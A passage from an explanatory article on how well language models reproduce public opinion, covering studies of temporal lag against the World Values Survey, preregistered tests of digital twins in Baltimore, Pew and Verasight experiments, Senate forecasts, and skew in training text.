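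A pollster could easily miss this. The model's answer for 2018 is very good, only 0.04 from the 2018 survey. But its answer for 1996 is also closer to the 2018 survey (0.10) than to the 1996 one (0.15), so both answers more or less describe 2018. Scoring only the most common answer would not reveal the problem, because "very bad" is the most common in all four rows. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases where opinion had shifted.

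### Forty countries over two decades

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, applied this kind of test to whole countries. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between 1999 and 2023. For every question, they asked each model ten times for a stated distribution and averaged the results.

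They combined ten questions into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare national values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, authority and the qualities children should learn. The other runs from "survival" to "self-expression" and covers happiness, trust, homosexuality, petitions and national priorities. A country's score on an axis is

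(1/n) · Σ sᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where n is the number of items, xᵢ the country's average on item i, μᵢ and σᵢ the average and standard deviation across all respondents in the survey data, and sᵢ is +1 or −1, so that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive. For example, respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, with an average of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. A country that averages 5.2 scores (5.2 − 3.58)/3.21 = 0.50 on that item.

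When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. When the prompt didn't name the country, the average error was 0.49 to 0.62 units, so the models distinguish one country from another. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and a shortage of text in their languages doesn't obviously explain them.

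Daryani and colleagues then looked for the anchor wave of every country except four that had hardly changed. Their magnitude ratio uses the distance a country moved on the map instead of W.

| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.6-Plus | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag behind the latest survey, years | 4.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.6–6.6 | 2.6–7.0 | 4.0–8.1 | 4.9–9.3 |
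| Median lag, years | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Countries closest to their latest survey | 56% | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| Median magnitude ratio, 36 countries that changed | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Median magnitude ratio, 10 that moved in one direction | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The averages obscure large differences between countries. Gemini and Qwen showed no lag for more than half of the countries and an average lag of ten or eleven years for the rest.

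The last row is the fairest measure of how much change the models captured, because it covers only the ten countries that kept moving in roughly one direction, among them Germany, Brazil and Turkey. A country that reverses direction ends up near its starting point, which makes the ratio unreliable. For these ten countries, the models predicted between 45% and 68% of the change. They mostly got the general direction right, but nearly every country in the sample became more secular and more self-expressive, so a model could get the direction right by applying the same trend everywhere.

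Daryani and colleagues also tested whether the models placed changes in the right years. They compared each change a model predicted between two surveys with the country's actual change over those years, then shuffled the model's predicted changes into different periods and compared them again. If the timing was right, shuffling should make the match worse. It clearly did for Gemini and only just did for Claude. For GPT-5.5 it made a difference only among the 14 countries with four surveys, and for Qwen, whose predictions moved countries the furthest, it made none.

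The models had even more trouble predicting reversals. In India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values moved one way and then turned back sharply. The predictions also turned sharply at the right survey in seven of the 24 combinations of country and model, but they covered at least half the real distance in only four: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's predictions for Zimbabwe turned at the right survey but covered 19% of the distance.

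The models also tended to overstate change in Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, which had barely changed in the surveys, although four countries are too few to say much. Naming the year of the latest survey didn't make the models' placements more accurate, but Daryani and colleagues caution that the models may still contain information about past values that a simple mention of the year doesn't bring out.

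### The same test, one question at a time

Combining ten questions can hide what happens to each one. *ChronoCulture* analyzes each question separately. Saha and colleagues collected 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the ISSP, asked in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They formed 10,360 pairs, each matching an older and a newer year for the same question and country. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to state the distribution of answers for each year.

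A poor prediction might only mean that a model has little information about a country. So for each model, Saha and colleagues dropped the quarter of question–country pairs where its undated answer was furthest from every available survey. The results below cover the remaining 7,767 pairs per model, so they make the models look somewhat better than they would on the full set. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

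| Recorded change in opinion (W) | Both predictions within 0.10 of their surveys | Both predictions closest to the same survey | Identical predictions for both years | Median magnitude ratio, identical predictions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 82–89% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 76–85% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 67–79% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 |

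Across all the shifted pairs, both of a model's predictions were closest to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of cases, and each prediction was closest to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15%. When the shift is small, this is weak evidence against a model, since an ordinary prediction error can be larger than the change itself. But both predictions were still closest to the same year's survey in at least two-thirds of the pairs with the largest shifts.

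The magnitude ratio falls down the table roughly as it would if the size of a model's changes had little to do with the size of the real ones. For example, a model that moved every answer by 0.05 would have a ratio of 1 where the surveys recorded a change of 0.05, and 0.25 where they recorded 0.20. The low ratios for large shifts are still a failure, and sampling error in the surveys can't account for them. Saha and colleagues estimate that two samples of 500 people from an unchanged population would typically differ by a W of only 0.016. However, changes in translation or fieldwork could account for some of the largest recorded shifts, and a model shouldn't be expected to predict those.

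The models were better at predicting the direction of change. When opinion had moved a long way and a model predicted any change at all, it usually got the direction right. But the models also predicted a noticeable change in 30% to 36% of the pairs where opinion had been stable.

Naming a year in the prompt helped little overall. It brought the answer closer to that year's survey for 20% to 44% of items and pushed it further away for about as many. Naming the older year did help in pairs with the largest shifts, reducing W by 0.03 to 0.05. Naming the newer year hardly helped, however much opinion had changed. For pairs in which opinion had moved little, asking once without a year and using that answer for both dates worked better, giving two accurate predictions in 64% to 88% of pairs, compared with 54% to 80% when the prompts named the years.

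Political questions were among the hardest. On democracy and political engagement, both predictions were accurate for 71% of stable pairs but only 17% of pairs with a shift of 0.10 or more. For those larger shifts, the models' predictions moved in the right direction about half the time on democracy, social inequality and work, compared with 94% on the ISSP's family questions. Pollsters therefore can't rely on a model's accuracy on a political question when opinion is stable to judge how well it will do once opinion shifts.

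Saha and colleagues also tried two other wordings of the instructions on 300 of the pairs, using Llama. The new wordings changed the answers by an average W of 0.06 to 0.07, as much as many of the real shifts in opinion. The main patterns held, but anyone running the test on a single question should try several wordings before drawing strong conclusions from the result.

Models can be just as insensitive to the year in a narrower population. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, used surveys of staff who monitor organisations' computer systems for attacks. The SANS Institute, a security-training company, published these surveys for every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. Seven models, most of them now old, predicted each year's percentages. Their predictions fit the real percentages weakly in every year and didn't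 follow the changes between years.

Giarimpampa and colleagues also looked for a drop in accuracy after each model's training cutoff and found none. This shouldn't reassure pollsters much, because the models also did badly on the years before their cutoffs, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### How much of the lag is real

An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), seems to contradict all this. It compared models with the last three waves of the World Values Survey on 75 questions and found that the models fitted the newest wave best. But it included only countries that a model already matched well enough in the newest wave. If a country passed partly by luck, that luck won't extend to the older waves, so the selection favours the newest one.

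But Daryani and colleagues found the same thing without selecting countries this way. On average across the 36 countries, all four models were closest to the latest survey. Claude's average distance was 0.180 from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before, even though the latest survey was the best match for only 36% of countries. An example with three invented countries shows how both can be true.

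| Distance from the model's answer to | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest survey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Previous survey | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

On average, the latest survey matches the model much better than the previous one because of country A, while the previous survey matches slightly better in the other two countries. A count of countries ignores the size of these differences, so the average is more useful for estimating how wrong a model is likely to be. The count is a better measure of how often an older survey would have been a closer match, but many of those differences may be too small to be meaningful.

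A more serious problem with the lag figure is that errors can only push the anchor wave back in time, because it can be earlier than the latest survey but never later. Suppose that support for a policy was 50% in 2006, 54% in 2012 and 58% in 2018. A model's picture is fully up to date, centred on 58%, but its answers are off by 5 points, half the time too high and half the time too low. An answer of 63% is closest to the 2018 survey, which gives a lag of zero, and an answer of 53% is closest to the 2012 survey, which gives a lag of six years. The average lag is then three years, although the model isn't behind.

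The models' average errors were 0.15 to 0.24 units on the cultural map, while at least eight of the 36 countries, including Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands, moved less than 0.15 units per decade. In countries like these, chance may largely determine the anchor wave.

Picking a survey at random for each country gives a simple baseline. Daryani and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from the dates of their surveys. The average lag would be a little over eight years, and the latest survey would be picked for 30% of countries. All four models did better than that, so their answers do lean towards recent surveys. The evidence for Claude is weak, because its confidence interval for the lag, 4.9 to 9.3 years, includes the random figure, and it matched the latest survey for only 36% of countries.

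Across the six models Saha and colleagues tested, the undated answer was closest to the newest survey for 46% to 48% of the combinations they kept, so an older survey was closer more than half the time. This alone is not strong evidence that the models' picture of opinion is old, because many questions had three or more surveys to choose from. Saha and colleagues provide a random baseline for Llama, in which chance would have picked the newest survey about 41% of the time. Llama picked it 46% of the time, so its answers were slightly more up to date than chance.

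Neither comparison can show whether a model's picture of opinion is old or just inaccurate. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what lag a current but inaccurate model would show. They could take the latest survey, add random errors as large as the model's own, find which survey the result matches best, and repeat this many times. If the real model's lag is clearly longer than the simulated lags, its picture is old. Neither study includes this baseline. Researchers could also fit a trend line to the surveys and let the matching date fall after the last survey, so that errors in both directions could cancel out.

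The direction of the models' errors offers a rough check in the meantime. Most countries were becoming more secular and more self-expressive, so a model with an old picture of opinion should place them too far towards the traditional and survival ends. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 did place countries slightly too far towards the traditional end. But on the other axis, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression, and Gemini showed no bias. A simple delay of five or six years wouldn't produce this pattern, although a general tilt towards liberal answers could be hiding a lag on the second axis.

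The pairs in *ChronoCulture* support the same conclusion. When both predictions in a pair were closest to the same survey, that survey was the newer one slightly more often than the older one. There is good evidence that models tend to give much the same picture for every year, but the age of that picture seems to vary by country and question. The averages of 4.5 to 7.0 years probably overstate the delay.

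### What a lag costs

The error from a model's outdated picture of opinion is roughly L × v, where L is the lag in years and v is the number of points opinion moves each year. If support for a policy has risen by two points a year to 62%, a model with a six-year lag would show 50% support. That 12-point error is about four times the margin of error of a random survey of 1,000 people. If opinion moves by only 0.2 points a year, the same lag produces an error of about one point, which few users would notice.

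Two points a year is a fast change in opinion, but it can happen. Approval of army rule in Bangladesh rose by an average of 1.5 points a year between 1996 and 2018, so in 2018 a six-year-old picture of opinion would have put approval about 9 points too low. This estimate assumes steady change, but an event after the model's training cutoff can shift opinion by as much in a week.

The published lags are also measured from the latest survey, not from today. The latest American survey in Daryani and colleagues' data is from 2017. A model that matched it perfectly would have a lag of zero, but a pollster who used that model in December 2026 would report what Americans thought nine years earlier.

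## Testing on questions and events the model cannot have read about

Daryani, Saha and their colleagues used surveys that were already public to estimate which period the models' picture of opinion reflects. The results may have been in the models' training data. When a model's answers match a published survey, the model may have inferred how people of different backgrounds think, or it may be repeating the published figures.

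Memorized poll results can help a model predict a survey it never saw. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) points out that pollsters have published thousands of results on how Americans rate Donald Trump. A model that repeats the usual figure will be close to the next poll's result. It could pass a check against published polls and still have no information about how people reacted to last week's news, which is often what the client is paying to find out.

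An out-of-sample test removes this help by using answers or events that did not exist, or were not public, when the model was trained.

### Freezing the prediction

The simplest test uses a survey published after the model's training cutoff. This is better than nothing, but developers' stated cutoffs are only approximate, and a researcher who already has the human answers can keep adjusting the prompt until the synthetic answers match them.

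Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, used a stricter design that other pollsters could copy.

1. Finish the questionnaire. Choose the model version, prompt and settings using old data only.
2. Generate the synthetic answers.
3. Deposit the predictions in a dated registry, along with the rules for scoring them.
4. Collect the human answers.
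5. Score the predictions by those rules, and report every departure from them.

Researchers call the third step preregistration. It ensures that the model can't be recalling the results, because none exist yet, and it stops anyone from tuning the prompt or the scoring afterwards. Researchers can do this whenever a survey adds a question, after the questionnaire is final and before the first person answers it. The test also remains usable for new models, since each wave of the survey can include questions that no model has seen.

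Storing the raw synthetic answers is also useful. Bafna and colleagues discovered that a coding error had discarded valid answers on four questions when they calculated their registered predictions. Because they had kept the raw answers, they could redo the calculation without running the model again, and they report both versions.

### The last survey carried forward

A prediction also needs something to beat. If a survey has asked the question before, the obvious rival is the last human result, carried forward unchanged. It is free, and it came from people. A simple score compares the two in the same way as the proportionate reduction in error, with the last survey as the baseline:

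skill = 1 − (error of the silicon sample / error of the last survey).

Suppose last year's survey put support for a policy at 52%, a silicon sample puts it at 57%, and this year's survey comes out at 55%. The silicon sample is off by 2 points and last year's figure by 3, so the skill score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A score of zero means the silicon sample was as accurate as last year's figure, and a negative score means it was less accurate.

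When opinion is stable, the last survey is very hard to beat as a predictor of the next one. Two random samples of 1,000 people from the same evenly split population differ by 1.8 points on average. A silicon sample that matched the true figure exactly would still differ from the new survey by about 1.3 points, because the new survey has its own sampling error. Its skill would be only 0.29, and no real silicon sample is that accurate.

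Bafna and colleagues' data show how strong this rival can be. The Baltimore Area Survey interviews a new sample of residents of Baltimore City and Baltimore County every year, with 1,271 respondents in 2025 and 1,161 in 2026. It asked 44 questions in both years. Bafna and colleagues ranked these by their average answer in each year and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

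where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Between 2025 and 2026, ρ was 0.98.

This doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the ranking would have stayed the same if every average had risen by the same amount. But the averages are available for six of the repeated questions, on problems with transport, and they moved by 0.00 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

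Those six questions also show how a silicon sample can look more predictive than it is. Bafna and colleagues gave each digital twin the 2025 answers of the person it represented, including answers to these questions. Every twin whose prompt contained a valid answer repeated it exactly. The synthetic distributions were statistically indistinguishable from the 2026 human ones on all six, but only because the twins had copied the 2025 answers.

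### New questions in Baltimore

When a question is new, there is no earlier result to carry forward, so a silicon sample is more useful. Bafna and colleagues built a twin of each 2025 respondent from the person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. They asked GPT-4.1, which had beaten six other models in a pilot on older data, to predict answers to 22 questions that were in the 2026 survey but not the 2025 one. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before anyone had answered.

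The table shows how well the model ranked the 22 questions. The last column compares two random halves of the human sample, which gives an idea of how well any prediction could do.

| Questions ranked by | Model and people, ρ | Two halves of the human sample, ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
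| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

A ρ of 0.71 across 22 questions means the model typically missed a question's true rank by about five positions. Memory of the 2026 answers can't explain this correlation, and two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers alone reached only about 0.2. With so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 0.90. With the predictions as registered, before the coding fix, ρ falls to 0.62, and the result for employment no longer meets the threshold that Bafna and colleagues had set.

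Ten of the 22 questions had already appeared in the survey in 2024, so GPT-4.1 could have seen the earlier results. When Bafna and colleagues repeated the test without those ten, ρ rose to 0.80, so exposure to the 2024 results doesn't explain the model's success either.

The published averages for each question also allow the model to be compared with always guessing the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale. On the twelve newer questions, the model missed the human average by 0.06, while guessing the midpoint would have missed by 0.17. On the ten questions from 2024, the model missed by 0.17, and the midpoint would have missed by 0.19. The model was therefore most useful where no earlier answers existed. For the other ten questions, a pollster could have looked up the 2024 results, which would have been much more accurate than the model if answers had changed as little as they did on the questions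 repeated from 2025.

Many of the big errors were about everyday local life. The model predicted that residents walked a few times a week, when the average answer was closer to a few times a month. It also predicted that 75% would want to stay in their current home, compared with 30% in the survey. For fear of deportation, probably the question most affected by the news, it predicted an average of 0.02, and the actual average was 0.16.

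The synthetic answers were also distributed differently from the human ones, which the averages don't show. A statistical test distinguished the two sets on 20 of the 22 questions, usually because the twins' answers clustered on one or two options. For example, 85% of twins chose "a few times a week" for walking, but only 16% of people did. Training GPT-4.1 further on 85 respondents from an earlier wave improved its ranking of the questions by spread, to 0.43 or 0.44, but barely improved its ranking by average.

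The model also did not predict the size of group differences well. Across the 21 questions with usable predictions, full-time workers and unemployed people differed by an average of 0.72 standard deviations in the synthetic data and 0.32 in the human data. Part of this discrepancy is an artefact, because the synthetic answers had a smaller standard deviation, which makes differences measured in those units look larger. The human figure also rests on only 51 unemployed respondents. Even so, someone who took the predictions literally would greatly overestimate how much employment matters.

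Bafna and colleagues recommend using simulations only to choose which draft questions deserve a proper pilot, and would still get every published estimate from people. That seems right, because this choice can tolerate a ranking that is off by five places, and the pilot will catch some of the mistakes. Even this use needs more evidence, since the study covers one survey, one metropolitan area and one model family. The simulations also failed to predict conservative–liberal differences, although these were small in Baltimore and hard to measure even with human respondents.

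### Pew's digital twins

Pew tested digital twins against its own surveys and published the results in September 2026. Smith and colleagues found that the twins' estimates were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

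Pew's twins also answered factual questions correctly more often than the people they were supposed to represent. Bafna and colleagues cite this result because they saw the same thing in Baltimore, where 56% of residents said they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the model predicted 4%. A model given the persona of someone who pays little attention to the news has still been trained on the news. This matters for any survey that asks whether people have heard of a politician, a brand or a bill, and probably for opinion questions as well, since many people form their first opinion of a policy when an interviewer describes it to them.

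Pew is committed to interviewing people, but its findings are consistent with those from Baltimore, where Bafna and colleagues looked for and found a good use for simulated respondents.

### Verasight's attempts to build a better sample

Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of people, has published a series of experiments with silicon samples. It has a commercial interest in showing that silicon samples don't work, and one of the researchers, G. Elliott Morris, is also one of its polling clients. The later experiments are still useful, because the researchers tried hard to make the method succeed and report where it did.

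In the first experiment in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) turned the demographic details and party of 1,500 respondents into personas and asked OpenAI models three questions. GPT-4o-mini came within about four points of the human result on approval of Trump. The third question, which the model was unlikely to have seen in a poll, was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The model put the wrong side ahead and gave almost no "don't know" answers. Across the experiment, the average error for subgroups was 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest.

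Better models and more information didn't reliably help. Verasight reports that o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the first report was drafted, did worse than GPT-4o-mini. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to reason step by step and also gave it each person's voting history and view of Trump's tariffs. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, accuracy improved on some questions and fell on others, and the model missed by 11.3 points on immigration. In a third experiment, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions, most of them outside politics, and missed by an average of 14.5 points per answer option.

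Morris and colleagues then built the strongest version they could, which they called THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records and added facts about each person's local area. Because census records don't include political views, the researchers used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 received each complete profile and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. The researchers then weighted the results as they would in an ordinary poll.

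| Question | Average error per answer option, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| Average of all 16 questions | 6.6 |

The first two errors are roughly as large as Morris and colleagues would expect from a real poll of 1,000 people. But pollsters ask those two questions most often, so the last published poll would probably have done just as well. GPT-5.4 did worst on the US operation in Venezuela, which happened after its training.

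But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because Americans have argued about statehood for Washington, D.C. for decades and THESEUS's estimate was still off by almost nine points. Morris and colleagues point out that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in the congressional vote. The profiles contained all three, so the model had little left to infer on those questions. It was much less accurate when those traits predicted the answer less well.

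Increasing the sample from 500 synthetic people to 5,000 reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. The errors within parties were much larger than the overall error, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model pulled both parties towards an even split. Pew's twins instead exaggerated group differences. The answer format may explain some of this difference, since a model that has to pick one answer for each Republican may pick the same one nearly every time, whereas a model that gives probabilities can divide them between answers for each person.

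Feeding live news to the model didn't improve accuracy either. What did help, particularly on recent events, was asking a model to research the topic and estimate the national result directly. Morris and colleagues then moved the synthetic respondents halfway towards that estimate. If pᵢ is the probability that respondent i supports a policy, the adjusted probability pᵢ′ satisfies

log(pᵢ′/(1 − pᵢ′)) = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) + δ,

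with the same δ for everyone. For example, if the synthetic respondents average 40% support and the researched estimate is 60%, the researchers choose the δ that brings the average to 50%. This keeps the respondents in the same order, from least to most supportive.

A model that researches a topic may well find a recent poll. In that case, part of the improvement from the adjustment comes from people another pollster interviewed, so the fair comparison is between the synthetic sample and that poll.

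Morris and colleagues estimate that 15,000 interviews like the ones they used for THESEUS would cost $65,000 to $70,000. They scored THESEUS against human percentages from the same pool of interviews, though GPT-5.4 never saw the answers to the 16 questions. Using the same pool probably made the test a little easier than predicting a separate survey.

### Fourteen Senate races

Elections make good out-of-sample tests because the result doesn't depend on another survey. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same researchers adapted their method to states. They drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 competitive races from a model of the electorate they had calibrated to the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate, and froze the forecasts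 five weeks before election day.

The score was the root-mean-square error of the margin between the two main candidates,

RMSE = √((1/n) · Σ(predicted margin − actual margin)²),

which penalises a few large misses more than many small ones.

| | Silicon samples | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
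| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were more accurate than the silicon samples, but they weren't very accurate. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that polls generally got the direction of the election right but understated the Democrats' advantage. The silicon samples understated it even more.

The squared RMSE is the squared lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so a shared lean like this can be separated from the rest of the error. Without the lean, the errors are about 6.0 points for the silicon samples (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and about 5.1 for the polls (√(6.4² − 3.8²)). Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from their smaller lean towards the Republicans, and the two methods were fairly close at telling one race from another.

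One would expect this lean from a sample that reflects 2024 too closely in a better year for Democrats. The calibration may have caused it rather than GPT-6. The polls leaned the same way, so something else may have affected both the polls and the forecasts. Comparing the forecasts with a baseline that simply reuses each state's 2024 result would show how much the synthetic voters added.

Fourteen races in one year are also a small test. Errors tend to run in the same direction across states, so the races amount to fewer than 14 independent results, and silicon samples could have beaten the polls in a different year. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that silicon samples have overtaken polls than for any exact gap in accuracy. GPT-6 may have read early polls of these races during training, which would only have made its task easier.

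Verasight also compared the synthetic voters with CNN's poll of actual voters. The synthetic differences between demographic groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents who lean to neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Argyle and colleagues had the same difficulty with independents in 2022, using a far weaker model. These three groups are often the ones a campaign most wants to understand, since it already has a good idea of how committed partisans will vote.

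### Following a campaign day by day

A single forecast can't show whether a model keeps up as opinion changes. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers that researchers had collected from a dozen systems almost every day during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The answers are timestamped, so they serve as fixed predictions even though nobody registered them.

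Parikh and colleagues asked each model, without assigning it a persona, what percentage of voters would say in an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They compared the answers with five polls from July to October.

All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers about Harris overstated her popularity. The median prediction was about 60% favourable, roughly 10 to 15 points above the average of the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. The polls showed a nearly even split between favourable and unfavourable opinions, so a forecast that repeated any one poll's result would probably have been more accurate than every model. For Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on which poll Parikh and colleagues used for comparison.

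Many of the models repeated the same figure for days before changing it, and GPT-4o never changed its figure for Trump. Versions with web access changed their answers more often but weren't consistently more accurate, which fits Verasight's experience with live news. News that a candidate had a good week doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had less information about Harris, who had only recently become the candidate, than about Trump, who had been in the news for a decade. Skewed training text may also explain the error. The comparison isn't exact, because the models were predicting the answers of people who had voted, while the polls covered all adults, registered voters or likely voters. This difference could explain a few points, and so much of the apparent error on Trump, but hardly a miss of 20 or 30 points on Harris.

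The models are also two years old, and current ones are much better at searching the web. A good search might well solve the problem by finding the latest favourability poll. The model would then be a convenient way to look up polls, but people would still have to conduct them.

### Predicting an effect is easier than predicting a level

Language models' best out-of-sample results come from predicting the results of experiments. Bafna and colleagues cite work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which models predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments. Some of those experiments had not yet been published, so memory can't account for all of the models' success. Vivalt's tests on randomised trials, which Recht found very impressive, gave similar results.

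These achievements are compatible with the models' failures on current opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, show one group a message, and ask both the same question. The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Suppose that 40% of people support a policy without the message and 46% with it, while a model predicts 55% and 63%. The model overestimates support by 15 and 17 percentage points, but its predicted effect of 8 points is close to the actual effect of 6.

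| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| Model | 55% | 63% | +8 |

The model's estimate of the level of support is off by 15 points or more, but it gets the direction of the message's effect right and its size roughly right. If the model's error in estimating support is b₀ without the message and b₁ with it, its error on the effect is b₁ − b₀. Any error common to both estimates cancels out, including most of the error from an outdated or skewed picture of opinion.

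The standard of success is also lower. Someone choosing between ten campaign messages needs to know which will work best, and a model that doubles every effect would still rank them correctly. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that models systematically overestimate effects, which matters much more for deciding whether the campaign is worth its cost than for choosing a message. The Baltimore comparison also uses rankings, so adding the same error to every question would leave ρ unchanged.

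A change in opinion over time is also a difference between two numbers, but it is probably harder for a model to predict than the difference between two groups in an experiment. Those groups answer at about the same time, and the researchers can put the message that separates them in the prompt. Between two waves of a survey, people live through events, arguments and price rises that nobody can list in full. If the later wave falls after the model's training, b₁ includes everything the model has missed, and nothing in b₀ cancels it.

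## Checking whose opinions the model reproduces

A model can be up to date and still give the opinions of an unrepresentative group. Most tests since 2023 have found that models' answers are closest to those of educated, well-off and secular people, and of people in Western countries. The evidence for this pattern is fairly good, though the differences between groups are small. There is much weaker evidence for the usual explanation, which is that these people write more of the text on the internet.

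### From the population to the training text

A person's opinion has to get through several stages to influence a model, and people drop out at each one.

ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the ITU's breakdown. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, 82% in towns and 63% in the countryside, and 79% among men and 74% among women. Leaving out people who are offline matters little for a poll of Americans or Germans, but it could matter a great deal for a poll in a poor country.

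Most people online write very little. Pew found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults. That figure is five years old and covers one site, but it gives an idea of how uneven posting can be.

Developers then use only part of what people write. Their crawlers can't reach private messages or closed groups, and their filters remove pages that look like spam or poor writing. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, the model in Argyle and colleagues' founding study, favoured pages that resembled books, Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and Western (*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, 2025).

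Finally, a small group of people rates answers during preference training. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues note in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that the raters for InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model from OpenAI, were mostly young people with college degrees, and almost none were 65 or older. People who vote on chatbots' answers in public are also unrepresentative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from Arena, a site where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but only about 25.9% of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations and 19.4% of internet users. The conversations date from 2023, so today's voters may be more varied.

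An example with 1,000 people shows how a small, talkative group can dominate the text. The share of people online comes from ITU's estimate and the pattern of posting from Pew's, but the opinions are invented.

| Group | People | In favour of a policy | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 240 | 40% | 0% |
| Online, rarely post | 570 | 50% | 3% |
| Online, post often | 190 | 70% | 97% |

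Among all 1,000 people, 51% favour the policy. Among the 760 who are online, 55% do. But if everyone posts what they think, 69% of the posts are in favour. In general,

share of posts in favour = Σ nᵍrᵍpᵍ / Σ nᵍrᵍ,

where nᵍ is the number of people in group g, rᵍ the number of posts each of them writes and pᵍ the share of them in favour. Leaving out the offline group moves the result by only 4 points in this example. Counting posts instead of people moves it by another 14.

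A model's answer won't simply be 69%, because its training text also includes news reports and published polls. Personas can also help by correcting the mix of ages, classes and parties. But they only remove the skew if people who post often think like people who fit the same description but rarely post. This is Eckman's condition for volunteer samples, applied to online writing.

Some evidence suggests that the condition fails. In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, researchers used a language model to work out the demographics and voting behaviour of social media users who had posted about the candidates before the 2020 US election. They then adjusted the results to match each state's population. The online sample was so skewed that they added a further correction for its bias, which improved the estimates.

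### Opinions that people keep to themselves

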